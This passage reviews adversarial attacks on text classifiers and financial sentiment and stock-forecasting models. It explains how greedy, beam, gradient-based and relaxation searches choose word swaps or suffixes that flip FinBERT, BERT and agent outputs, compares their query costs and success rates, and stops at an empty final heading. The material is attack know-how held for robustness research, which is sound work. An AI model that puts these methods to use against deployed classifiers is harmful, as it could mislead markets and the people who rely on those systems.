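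Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an older kind of text classifier, on long film reviews. PWWS cut its accuracy to 5.5% by changing 3.8% of the words, while ranking by saliency alone cut it to 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words. But PWWS has to test every candidate for every word before it makes its first change, and it does not revise its choice of substitutes as the sentence changes. It also swaps names of people, places and organisations for other names of the same type, an option that an attacker working on financial text would have to switch off.

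BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a single pass of BERT over the original sentence. Li and colleagues leave each word visible because hiding it would remove its meaning from the input. For example, if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT may just as well suggest "dog". For sentiment tasks, they also use dictionaries to remove antonyms. The attack can change only a set percentage of the words, those with the highest importance scores.

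BAE hides the word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions. It runs BERT again for each position, with the earlier replacements in place, so that later ones fit them. Garg and Ramakrishnan recognise that BERT may predict an opposite, such as "bad" for "good". They rely on a part-of-speech check and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8 to remove such words, though neither filter catches antonyms well.

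BAE can also insert words. With replacements alone, it was a weaker attack than TextFooler on short film reviews, reducing BERT's accuracy to 44.1% compared with TextFooler's 30.7%. When BAE could either replace or insert at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%. Insertion is poorly suited to financial text because one added word, such as "expected", can turn a reported result into a forecast.

### AGO, a hybrid of greedy and gradient search

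The alternating greedy optimisation (AGO) solver of Xie and colleagues chooses the tweet, the word and the replacement in turn. It picks the tweet and the word greedily, taking those that raise the model's prediction loss most. While it compares tweets, it adds each trial quote tweet to the day's collection, as a real attack would. The researchers suggest several existing measures for scoring words, including TextFooler's deletion score and the PWWS score.

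AGO does not test the replacements one by one. It places a blend of all the candidates at the chosen position:

Σₖ *û*ₖ *S*ₖ(*w*), where *û*ₖ = exp(*u*ₖ) / Σₗ exp(*u*ₗ).

Here *S*ₖ(*w*) is the embedding of candidate *k*, and the weights *û*ₖ are positive and sum to 1. The blend is a continuous relaxation of the yes-or-no switch *u* in the attack formula. The solver uses the gradient of the attack loss to shift weight towards the candidates that damage the forecast most, then picks the candidate with the largest weight. AGO is therefore a hybrid of greedy and gradient-based search, and only the gradient step needs white-box access.

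Xie and colleagues treated the choices differently because choosing which word to replace by blending would mix the embeddings of all the words in a tweet, collapsing it into one hypothetical word. Blending near-synonyms at a single position leaves the rest of the tweet intact. A purely greedy search avoids blends, but it needs a great many tests when there are many tweets and a large budget.

For the day with 10 tweets of 15 words and 1,200 possible one-word edits, if AGO scores each tweet once and then each word of the chosen tweet once, it needs 25 forecasts and a few gradient steps. But the best edit may be in a tweet it has already rejected. The gradient step also saves little here, since testing all eight candidates directly would certainly find the best one. It is more useful when the attacker has to fill several positions at once. A deletion attack needs no replacement word, so AGO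 becomes purely greedy.

### When the best single change is a mistake

Greedy search can fail even if it tests every candidate at every step. Suppose the correct label leads the runner-up by 1.0 in the model's raw scores, so an attack must lower this margin by 1.0 to flip the prediction. The attacker may change two words and has three possible swaps.

| Swaps made | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
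| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1.2 |

Greedy search takes A because 0.6 is the largest single fall. It then adds B or C, reaches 0.8 and fails because it has no budget left. B and C together would have succeeded. This pattern could arise when two words support the same label. In a sentence saying that profit climbed and margins improved, either verb might be enough to keep the label positive, so changing one has little effect until the other has changed too.

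Whether greedy search is safe from this trap depends on a property called submodularity, which means diminishing returns. Let *f*(*X*) be the largest fall that an attacker can achieve by changing only words in the set *X*. The function is submodular if, whenever *Y* contains all of *X* and *v* lies outside *Y*,

*f*(*X* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*Y*).

This rule means that a change never adds more after other changes than it would have before them. The example breaks the rule because C adds 0.3 on its own but 0.9 after B.

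If *f* is submodular and never falls as the set grows, a greedy search that takes the best available change at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result. For two changes, the guarantee is 75%. In the example, greedy search achieves 0.8 out of 1.2, or 67%, which is below the 75% that diminishing returns would guarantee.

Greedy search can fail even with this guarantee. Suppose the margin must fall by 1.0 to flip the label. If the best pair lowers it by 1.2, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it by only 0.9, so the attack may fail. The guarantee also does not cover TextFooler, which ranks the words once at the start and does not look for the best change at each step.

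Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that two kinds of text classifier have the property, but only in simplified form:

- A convolutional network, which reads text in short windows, qualifies if the windows do not overlap, the final weights are not negative, and the attacker uses only replacements that raise the network's internal signals. The proof also leaves out the layer that turns scores into probabilities.
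- A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, qualifies if its memory is a single number, its key weights are positive, and its response rises ever more slowly as the input grows.

FinBERT is a transformer, which is neither of these, so the proofs don't rule out pairs like B and C. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, since simple greedy search comes fairly close to more thorough methods. This is weak evidence, because the more thorough methods can also miss the best attack. Testing every pair of changes on short headlines could check whether the attacks are approximately submodular.

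Lei and colleagues also designed a search that can find such pairs. It uses gradients to pick the five most influential words, then tests combinations of their replacements. When allowed to change up to 20% of the words, it succeeded on 55.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 45.0% for ordinary greedy search, and took about a quarter of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the attacked model, a convolutional network, had random noise switched on during the attack, and noise can hide the effect of changing a single word.

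### What more queries buy

A query is one submission of a text to the victim model. For a 15-word tweet with 8 candidates per word and a budget of two words, the costs after the original prediction are easy to count:

- Greedy search with a ranking needs 15 queries to rank the words and 8 for each of two words, or 31 in all.
- Full greedy search, which reconsiders every word at each step, needs 15 × 8 = 120 queries for the first change and 14 × 8 = 112 for the second, or 232.
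- Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. If it keeps eight, it needs 120 + 8 × 112 = 1,016.
- Testing every pair of changes takes 6,720.

In the example with A, B and C, a beam of two would keep A and either B or C after the first step, and would then find the successful pair.

Genetic and swarm searches work with a population of altered texts, and Yoo and colleagues used 60 in their tests. A genetic search changes a random word in each text and combines the more successful texts. A swarm search combines each text with its own best earlier version and with the best version found so far in the population.

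Papers that introduce a new search often change the candidates too, which makes their results hard to compare. Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same candidates and constraints. The table shows their results for attacks on BERT using WordNet synonyms. The short film reviews average about 20 words, close to the length of a headline or tweet, and the Yelp reviews about 150. Query numbers are averages per successful attack.

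| Search | Success, short reviews | Queries | Success, Yelp reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Full greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam of eight | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On short texts, beam search gained about 12 percentage points over ranked greedy search, and the population methods did no better than beam search. Swarm search did better on the longer reviews but used three times as many queries as beam search. Across nearly all the tests, it used 6.3 times as many queries and succeeded only 1.2% more often. Beam search also changed fewer words than ranked greedy search, 4.5% of a Yelp review compared with 9.4%. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses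 beam search for this reason, and allows deletions as well as replacements.

The source of candidate words affected the success rate more than the search method did. On the short reviews, ranked greedy search succeeded on 17.0% of texts with counter-fitted embeddings and on 53.6% with HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning. With counter-fitted embeddings, no search method succeeded on more than 21.8% of texts.

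None of these tests limited the attacker to one or two words. When the attacker can change only one word, full greedy search tests every permitted edit, so no other search can do better. Testing all 6,720 pairs in the tweet takes 67 seconds at a hundredth of a second per query, so an attacker who has downloaded FinBERT has little reason to use a shortcut on a single headline.

### Attacks that prepare their substitutions in advance

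The number of queries matters when the model runs on someone else's server, because the operator can notice an account that sends hundreds of near-identical texts. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tries to find the influential words with fewer queries. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) go further and do most of the search before the attack begins.

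Running a modified TextFooler on a large number of film reviews showed which substitutions changed the label. Each substitution scored higher if it lowered the model's confidence more, succeeded more often and had more influence on the prediction in a simple local model of the classifier. It scored lower if it changed the meaning more. The scored substitutions form two dictionaries, one for turning positive texts negative and one for the reverse. The dictionaries overlap very little. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the opposite swap does not reliably make a negative review look positive.

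During the attack, the program checks the text's current label, chooses the matching dictionary and applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes. It then undoes any unnecessary substitutions. Enhos and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones on a BERT model trained on IMDb film reviews.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Enhos and colleagues | 99.7% | 27 |
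| E2A | 99.4% | 39 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.6% | 787 |
| PWWS | 97.4% | 1,439 |
| Swarm search | 100% | 104,624 |

The researchers report using 30% fewer queries than the previous best method. They name TextFooler as that method in their introduction, but the 30% figure matches the reduction relative to E2A, an attack that learns in advance which words matter but does not rank the replacements. The reduction relative to TextFooler is 74%.

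The count of 27 queries excludes the preparation, scoring about 250,000 word pairs. It also depends on scores refined during 2,000 earlier attacks on the same model, although the attack needed only 29 queries without that refinement. An attacker can do the preparation on a similar model instead. With a dictionary built that way and the same refinement, the attack needed 30 queries and succeeded 99.3% of the time.

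Query counts from different studies are hard to compare. On IMDb reviews, Li and colleagues reported 454 queries for BERT-Attack and 1,134 for TextFooler, whereas Enhos and colleagues found that TextFooler used fewer queries than BERT-Attack. Their average of 107 queries for TextFooler is also surprisingly low, since its ranking step alone takes about one query per word and Jin and colleagues put the average IMDb review at 215 words. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts or counted queries differently.

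The method should in principle carry over to financial sentiment, since anyone can build a dictionary on the public copy of FinBERT and try it on a firm's private variant. However, Enhos and colleagues tested only film reviews with two labels, and changed about 5% of the words, or roughly 11 in an average review. FinBERT's three labels allow six directions of change instead of two, so an attacker would need more dictionaries. A 12-word headline also has far fewer words to change.

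## How does a gradient-based search choose the words?

A greedy search measures the effect of each trial edit by running the edited text through the model. An attacker with white-box access can instead estimate the effect of every edit at once. The attacker runs the model forwards on the original text to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each number in each word's embedding increases.

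The simplest use of the gradient is to rank the words. *Breaking BERT* scores each word in a tweet by averaging the gradients of its word pieces, then tests synonyms for the high-scoring words on the model, much as TextFooler does. The ranking takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the tweet is. As with ranking by deletion, the top-ranked word may have no damaging synonym.

### HotFlip's estimate

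Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose the replacement as well. Let *e*(*w*) be the embedding of the current word, *e*(*c*) the embedding of a candidate, and *g* the gradient of the loss at *e*(*w*). The swap changes the loss by roughly

*g* · (*e*(*c*) − *e*(*w*)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that embeddings contain only two numbers, the gradient is (0.8, −0.4) and the current word is at (1.0, 0.5).

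| Candidate | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.40 + 0 = +0.40 |
| B: (1.0, −0.25) | (0, −0.75) | 0 + 0.30 = +0.30 |
| C: (0.5, 0.25) | (−0.5, −0.25) | −0.40 + 0.10 = −0.30 |

HotFlip would choose A. C would make the model more confident in the correct answer.

The true ranking may differ, because a gradient is accurate only for very small steps and a swap is a large one. Suppose the loss rises ever more slowly as the first number grows, so that the true change includes an extra term, −0.8 times the square of the change in that number. A then raises the loss by only 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. B doesn't change the first number, so it still raises the loss by 0.30 and is the better swap. The estimate also grows in proportion to the distance between the two words, so it favours distant candidates, for which it is least reliable.

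The usual remedy is to use the estimates to make a shortlist. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for one short phrase that misleads a model when added to any text. The search uses HotFlip's estimate to pick the top few tokens for each position in the phrase, then compares them by their actual loss.

Using gradients saves a lot of time when any token may replace any other. With FinBERT's vocabulary, a 15-token tweet has about 458,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing them all at a hundredth of a second each would take 76 minutes, while HotFlip can rank them after one forward and one backward pass. If each word has only eight candidates, there are 120 swaps, which an attacker can test directly in about a second.

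To make several changes to a text, HotFlip uses a beam search. It applies a swap, computes a new gradient for the altered text, and adds the estimate for the next swap to the running total. With a beam of *b* texts and *r* changes, this takes about *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for changing single characters, and their word-level version rarely worked. They required the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word and to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and they ruled out very common words and other forms of the same word. With these rules, they found only 41 successful attacks using one or two swaps, 2% of the film-review sentences that their convolutional network had classified correctly. Some of these attacks replaced a positive word in a very negative review with a stronger one, such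 as "good" with "terrific".

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gave HotFlip 50 candidates per word, taken from BERT's own predictions. HotFlip succeeded against BERT on 56% of film-review sentences when it could change up to 25% of the words, and on 9% when it could change only 5%, or one word in a sentence of 20. The victim models differed, so the 2% and the 9% are not strictly comparable, but the permitted edits clearly have a large effect on the success rate.

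### The joint optimisation solver

HotFlip changes a word in one large step, based on a gradient computed at the start. Continuous relaxation lets the binary variables in the attack formula take fractional values, so the attacker can take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

The joint optimisation (JO) solver of Xie and colleagues relaxes all three kinds of switch and adjusts them together, while their AGO solver relaxes only the choice of replacement.

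For that choice, JO uses the same softmax blend as AGO. If A, B and C have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.23 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total of 5.94 gives weights of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. The model then receives the weighted average of the three embeddings:

0.46 × (1.5, 0.5) + 0.37 × (1.0, −0.25) + 0.17 × (0.5, 0.25) ≈ (1.14, 0.18).

No word has this embedding, but the model can still process it because after the first step a transformer or recurrent network handles only lists of numbers. A small increase in A's score moves the blend slightly towards A, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the scores.

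All the possible blends of A, B and C form a triangle with the three words at its corners. The general term for such a region is a convex hull. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), a paper on training models to withstand attacks, gives three reasons for searching the hull: it contains every permitted substitute, it is the smallest convex region that does, and it has no gaps to stop a gradient method.

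For the choice of tweet and word, JO uses projected gradient descent. Each switch *m* or *z* may now lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the budget limits their sum. One round works as follows:

1. Run the model on the blended input and compute the attack loss, which falls as the forecast gets worse.
2. Move every switch a small distance in the direction that lowers this loss.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of values that respects the budget.

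The third step is the projection. Srikant and colleagues, whose method JO adapts, show that it is easy to compute. The solver raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. If the total would still be over budget, it subtracts the same amount from every value before applying these limits. Suppose a step leaves three words with switches of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget is one word. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.

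The blended input differs from a real attack in its fractional switches and extra tweets, as well as its replacement weights. If a tweet's switch is 0.5 and a word's switch is 0.7, their product is 0.35, so the word moves only 35% of the way from its original embedding to the blend of candidates. JO also adds an altered copy of every tweet during optimisation, because a tweet's switch gets no gradient if the copy is missing. On a day with 10 tweets, the model therefore processes 20 during the search, but only 11 in the final attack with a budget of one tweet.

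Xie and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to push the weights towards clear choices. The penalty is based on entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the weights are spread out and 0 when one option has all the weight. The blend of A, B and C has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have an entropy of 0.11. The penalty may not matter much in practice, since removing it left the paper's conclusions unchanged.

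Finally, JO rounds by keeping the tweets with the largest switches, up to the budget, and making the corresponding choice for the words and their replacements. One resulting attack changed "Is it breakout time" to "Is it appealing time" in a tweet listing four shares.

Xie and colleagues ran the search for up to 10 rounds and found that the loss settled after only about four. The success rate also rose over those four rounds, but then levelled off or fell. Success could fall while the loss stays flat if later rounds improve the blend in ways that are lost in rounding, although the paper does not test this explanation.

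Srikant and colleagues warn that optimising the positions and the replacements together can also leave the search stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. In their work on computer code, alternating between the two took twice as much computation per round but converged faster. They also averaged the loss over slightly randomised inputs, which helped the search escape such solutions. Xie and colleagues tried the same smoothing on stock forecasters and saw no benefit.

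### Ways to get back to real words

In the example, rounding turns a blend that is 46% A into pure A and discards the other 54%. If B caused much of the damage, the attack may stop working. HotFlip avoids this problem because its estimate is linear. A linear function over the triangle always has its best value at a corner, even if other points tie with it, so a real word always gets the best estimate. That estimate can be wrong, whereas a relaxation measures the model's loss exactly but at a point that doesn't correspond to any text.

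The attacker can also treat the weights as probabilities and draw a word at random, as Srikant and colleagues did, instead of keeping the word with the largest weight. A single draw would pick A 46% of the time, B 37% and C 17%. The attacker can make several draws, run the model on each resulting text and keep the best. Testing all the candidates is simpler for one word with three candidates, but for ten altered words with 50 candidates each, drawing is a practical way to explore the likely combinations.

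Hou and colleagues moved the random draws inside the search. Their attack uses the same fractional switches for positions and replacements, but in each round it draws 20 sets of actual choices, computes the gradient for each resulting text, and updates the fractions with the average gradient. The updates therefore reflect how real words affect the model. Without the random draws, the success rate fell by 6 to 14 percentage points.

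The attack's loss is the original label's raw score minus the highest other score, or zero if that difference is negative. Once the label has changed, this loss is zero, so the search can focus on reducing a separate penalty for unlikely words. The attack then draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that succeeds. If all 20 fail, it starts again from new fractions, up to 10 times.

### GBDA

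*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that looks for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single altered text. Most texts drawn from this distribution should mislead the model. GBDA keeps a table of scores Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into the probabilities of the tokens at that position.

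Drawing a token is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so GBDA uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise *g* to each score and computes

weight of token *j* at position *i* = exp((Θᵢⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ) / *T*) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + *g*ᵢᵥ) / *T*).

The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of getting the highest noisy score equals its softmax probability. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the result favors the token with the highest noisy score. If A, B and C again have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the noise is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the noisy scores are 1.2, 1.7 and −0.3.

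| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| *T* = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

At the lower temperature, the blend is almost exactly B. Different noise would often have produced a blend close to A, so over many rounds the search tries blends close to each real word, while the formula still has a gradient.

GBDA adjusts Θ to lower the sum of three terms: the margin by which the correct label leads, a penalty for text that is unlikely under a language model, and a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. It then samples actual texts and submits them to the classifier until it misclassifies one, up to 100 by default. Some samples fail even after a successful optimisation because the search minimised only an approximation, but the attacker learns this before using the text.

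The method does not limit how many words it can change. Each original token starts with a high score, which gives it a probability of about 0.99 in one of the paper's settings with BERT's vocabulary, and the two penalties discourage needless changes. In one news item, the attack changed "Turkey" to "Barcelona" in the phrase "accession talks with Turkey", and in another it changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers". Changes like these would make a financial report false.

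An attacker could discard sampled texts that exceed the budget or change a protected word, and Guo and colleagues note that the sampling stage allows such filters. Fixing the protected words before the search would be more efficient, because the optimised distribution may otherwise produce few acceptable texts.

GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. The language model that scores fluency must split text into the same tokens as the victim model, and Hou and colleagues found that the published code supported only BERT. The chosen tokens can also change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, "jui" followed by "cy" spells "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that such errors affected about 2% of tokens and rarely mattered. An attack took about 20 seconds per text.

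### ChameleonAttack

ChameleonAttack, which Liu and colleagues tested on FinBERT and FinGPT, uses relaxation to choose a suffix of *N* tokens and appends it to the original sentence, which stays unchanged. Its mathematics is close to that of JO and GBDA, but it is not a word-level attack, so its results are little evidence of what swapping one word can do.

Let *x* be the original text, *s* the suffix and *y*₁, …, *y*_M the output that the attacker wants. The discrete problem is to choose real tokens for *s* that minimise

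*L*_D(*s*) = Σₖ CE(model(*x*, *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁), *y*ₖ),

where CE is the cross-entropy for the wanted token. The relaxed problem replaces each token of the suffix with a list of weights over the whole vocabulary, none negative and adding up to 1, and minimises the same loss, now called *L*_C.

To return to real tokens, the attack limits how many weights at each position may differ from zero. The limit is

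*S* = exp(number of wanted output tokens that the model still gets wrong).

At each position, the attack keeps the *S* largest weights and rescales them to add up to 1. For A, B and C, an *S* of 2 would drop C and leave weights of 0.55 and 0.45. *S* is about 20 when three tokens are wrong, so each position can blend up to about 20 tokens, and it falls to 1 when none are wrong, which leaves a single token. When *S* is not a whole number, the attack rounds it up or down at random so that the average equals *S*.

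The formula suits a model such as FinGPT, which generates its answer in tokens. FinBERT outputs a single label, so *M* is presumably 1 and *S* can only be 2.72 before the label changes and 1 afterwards. The search would then, from the start, blend only two or three tokens at each position.

When *S* reaches 1, the procedure keeps only the largest weight, as ordinary rounding does, but it narrows the blend during the search, so the optimiser can still compensate for the narrowing. The most direct evidence from financial text that the rounding method matters comes from Liu and colleagues, who report that ordinary rounding at the end cut the success rate on FinBERT from 92.5% to 72.8%, while a fixed limit of ten tokens gave 81.5%.

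The resulting suffix is usually gibberish, so a second language model, a fine-tuned version of T5, rewrites it as fluent text before the attacker appends it. This is another way that the text the victim model receives differs from the text the search optimised, and T5's wording may no longer mislead the model.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the best relaxed loss is never higher than the best discrete loss, or *L*\*_C ≤ *L*\*_D. A real token is a list of weights with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every real suffix is also a permitted relaxed suffix with the same loss. The relaxed search can choose any of these suffixes or use blends of tokens, so its best loss cannot be higher. The same argument applies to JO, apart from its extra copies of the tweets.

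This does not guarantee a good attack after rounding. For example, if a model has two labels and the attack has one position to fill, the attack succeeds if the loss for the wrong label is below 0.69.

| Input | Loss for the wrong label | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| 55% A, 45% B | 0.40 | yes |
| A alone | 0.95 | no |
| B alone | 0.80 | no |

If these are the only two candidates and this is their best blend, the theorem holds, because 0.40 is below 0.80. But neither real token changes the label, and keeping the one with the larger weight selects A, the worse of the two. The theorem does not bound the gap.

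It also concerns the true minimum of the relaxed problem, which gradient descent may not find because a neural network's loss has many local minima. A search that stopped at a relaxed loss of 0.85 would still be above the best discrete loss.

The inequality may be more useful to a defender than to an attacker. In this example, a proof that the relaxed loss never falls below 0.69 would show that no choice of real tokens can change the label. The evidence that relaxation helps an attacker comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

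### Attacking without gradients

HotFlip, JO, GBDA and ChameleonAttack need white-box access. The attacker must be able to feed altered embeddings into the model and compute gradients through it, so even a service that returns exact probabilities is not enough. FinBERT is public, so an attacker can do this with it. To use JO on a firm's stock forecaster, the attacker would need the trained model and the tweets and prices it was about to process. Liu and colleagues list the white-box assumption among their method's limitations.

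An attacker without access to the target's gradients can run the search on a substitute model and try the results on the target. Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's distribution on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 samples from it per text to a BERT classifier until the predicted label changed, using only that label from each query. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 2.6% on Yelp reviews, with an average of 43 queries per text, and from 95.1% to 8.8% on short news items, with an average of 107.

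These figures make the method look more effective than it may be in practice, for two reasons. Guo and colleagues had trained GPT-2 for the same task as the target, and a real attacker may not have comparable labelled data. The altered texts also differed more from the originals. On the news items, the average similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.82 when the researchers attacked BERT directly. They found that weakening the similarity penalty made attacks transfer better, so an attacker limited to one careful substitution should expect much less success.

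Hou and colleagues' results were less encouraging for attackers. For every kind of attack, texts that had fooled one model were much less successful against another. The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues could keep drawing new texts until one worked. An attacker who can query a firm's classifier hundreds of times can do the same, but one who must publish a press release once, without access to the firm's system, is closer to the situation that Hou and colleagues tested.

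An attack can also optimise a distribution over substitutes with queries alone. The attack in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation* (Ni, Gong and Liu, 2025) starts by giving every candidate for a word the same probability. It then repeatedly draws a batch of altered texts, scores each for its effect on the model and its similarity to the original, and shifts probability towards the substitutes in the best-scoring texts.

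If the target returns only a label, the search has nothing to guide it until a random draw happens to fool the model. Rounding is also a problem again, because when the search ends, the attack picks the most probable substitute for each word separately and may never have tested that combination on the model. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the best text that the model has already misclassified.

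## How often do the attacks succeed, and does gradient search beat greedy search?

Published success rates for attacks on financial text models range from about 4% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they let the attack change. Until those differences are clear, the rates don't reliably show which search method works better.

### What a success rate counts

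The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked texts on which the attack succeeds. Xie and colleagues attack only the instances that the model first gets right, and compute

ASR = Σₜ δ(*ŷ*′ₜ ≠ *y*ₜ) / Σₜ δ(*ŷ*ₜ = *y*ₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is the correct answer for instance *t*, *ŷ*ₜ is the prediction before the attack, *ŷ*′ₜ is the prediction after it, and δ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of predictions that were right before the attack, and the numerator is the number of those that became wrong.

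The flip rate is the share of attacked texts whose label changes, including from wrong to right. tommijohnsen reports flip rates for the GPT-4o paraphrasing attack on FinBERT of 30% on Financial PhraseBank, 54% on Twitter Financial News Sentiment and 50% on SEntFiN. FinBERT was trained on Financial PhraseBank, which may be why a smaller share of labels flipped there.

Suppose that a classifier labels ten headlines, eight of them correctly, and an attack changes four labels. These predictions are invented.

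| Headline | Correct label | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | neutral |
| 2 | negative | negative | neutral |
| 3 to 8 | various | all correct | no change |
| 9 | positive | neutral | positive |
| 10 | negative | neutral | positive |

The same ten predictions support five different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | from 8 of 10 to 7 of 10 | 10 points |
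| New errors as a share of all headlines | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| ASR as Xie and colleagues use it | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Error rate after the attack | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Flip rate | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The fall in accuracy is the smallest because the attack accidentally corrected the classifier's label for headline 9. Cioboata and Bildea report 90.85%, which fits none of these rows because they counted labels that stayed the same after the meaning had changed.

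The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues divide by the size of the whole dataset, and the success rates they report for AI agents match the fall in accuracy. They attacked FinRobot, an equity research agent, with several language models inside it. Its accuracy fell by 53 points with Qwen3-8B (from 89.4% to 36.2%) and by 38 points with Falcon-7B (from 57% to 19%), so Falcon ranks as more robust by this measure. Qwen ranks as more robust when the losses are divided by the number of originally correct answers, because Falcon had fewer to lose and lost about 67% of them, compared with about 60% for Qwen.

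Studies of general text classifiers often report accuracy before the attack (*A*) and after it (*A*′). If the attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, the attack success rate (ASR) is (*A* − *A*′) / *A*. Jin and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is an ASR of about 87%.

F1 is another measure of how well the model predicts. It combines precision, the share of "up" forecasts that were right, with recall, the share of actual rises that the model forecast:

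F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Xie and colleagues attack only correct forecasts, so F1 starts at 1. If the attack overturns forecasts of rises and falls about equally often, F1 drops to roughly 1 minus the attack success rate, so F1 adds little information beyond that rate here.

All these measures also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attack succeeds if just one altered version works. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, added typing errors to film-review sentences and made at least 100 versions of each. At the lowest level of damage, a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) still classified 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the sentences. The 35.5% figure applies when the attacker can test versions privately, while 90.1% is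 closer to the model's accuracy when the attacker must publish without testing.

### One changed word against stock forecasters

Xie and colleagues used a dataset of 10,824 instances, each pairing one share's tweets and prices with its next price move. They trained on 9,416 instances and held out 1,408, from seven separate periods, for testing. The attacked models were StockNet and two simpler recurrent networks, FinGRU and FinLSTM, which process tweets and prices with the same first component as StockNet. The researchers kept the version of FinGRU that did best on the test data and trained FinLSTM the same way. Some of these two models' forecasts may therefore be correct by chance, which could make them easier to overturn.

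Each attack added one quote tweet with one altered word. The table compares the two solvers, joint optimisation (JO) and alternating greedy optimisation (AGO), with random alterations. F1 after the attack is in brackets.

| Victim | Edit | Random | JO | AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | replacement | 4.5% (0.96) | 16.8% (0.84) | 11.8% (0.88) |
| FinGRU | replacement | 5.1% (0.95) | 16.4% (0.85) | 14.1% (0.87) |
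| FinLSTM | replacement | 11.9% (0.89) | 16.5% (0.85) | 19.7% (0.78) |
| StockNet | deletion | 3.6% (0.97) | 12.1% (0.89) | 11.0% (0.89) |
| FinGRU | deletion | 4.0% (0.96) | 10.2% (0.85) | 10.6% (0.91) |
| FinLSTM | deletion | 11.9% (0.89) | 12.1% (0.89) | 11.6% (0.89) |

When the attacker can replace a word, choosing it carefully helps. On average, the JO solver beat random replacement by 9.4 percentage points and the AGO solver beat it by 8.0. JO did better than AGO on StockNet and FinGRU but worse on FinLSTM.

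Deletion succeeded less often than replacement, by 5.1 points for JO and 4.1 for AGO. This is expected, since deletion offers only one option per word, while replacement offers several. The deletion results on FinGRU look odd because JO and AGO had almost the same success, yet F1 fell to 0.85 under JO and only to 0.91 under AGO. Either JO's successes mostly involved one kind of forecast, or the table contains a misprint.

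On FinLSTM, deleting a carefully chosen word succeeded no more often than deleting a random one, and random replacement and random deletion both had a success rate of 11.9%. These results suggest that the added tweet overturned many of FinLSTM's forecasts regardless of its wording. Adding an unaltered copy of a tweet would test this directly, but the paper only compares adding an altered copy with adding nothing.

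The deletion results are also the fairest comparison of greedy and gradient-based search in this study, because AGO is purely greedy when it has no replacement to choose. AGO and JO differed by at most 1.1 points on each of the three models. Xie and colleagues see no significant difference between them for deletion and prefer JO because it is more efficient.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

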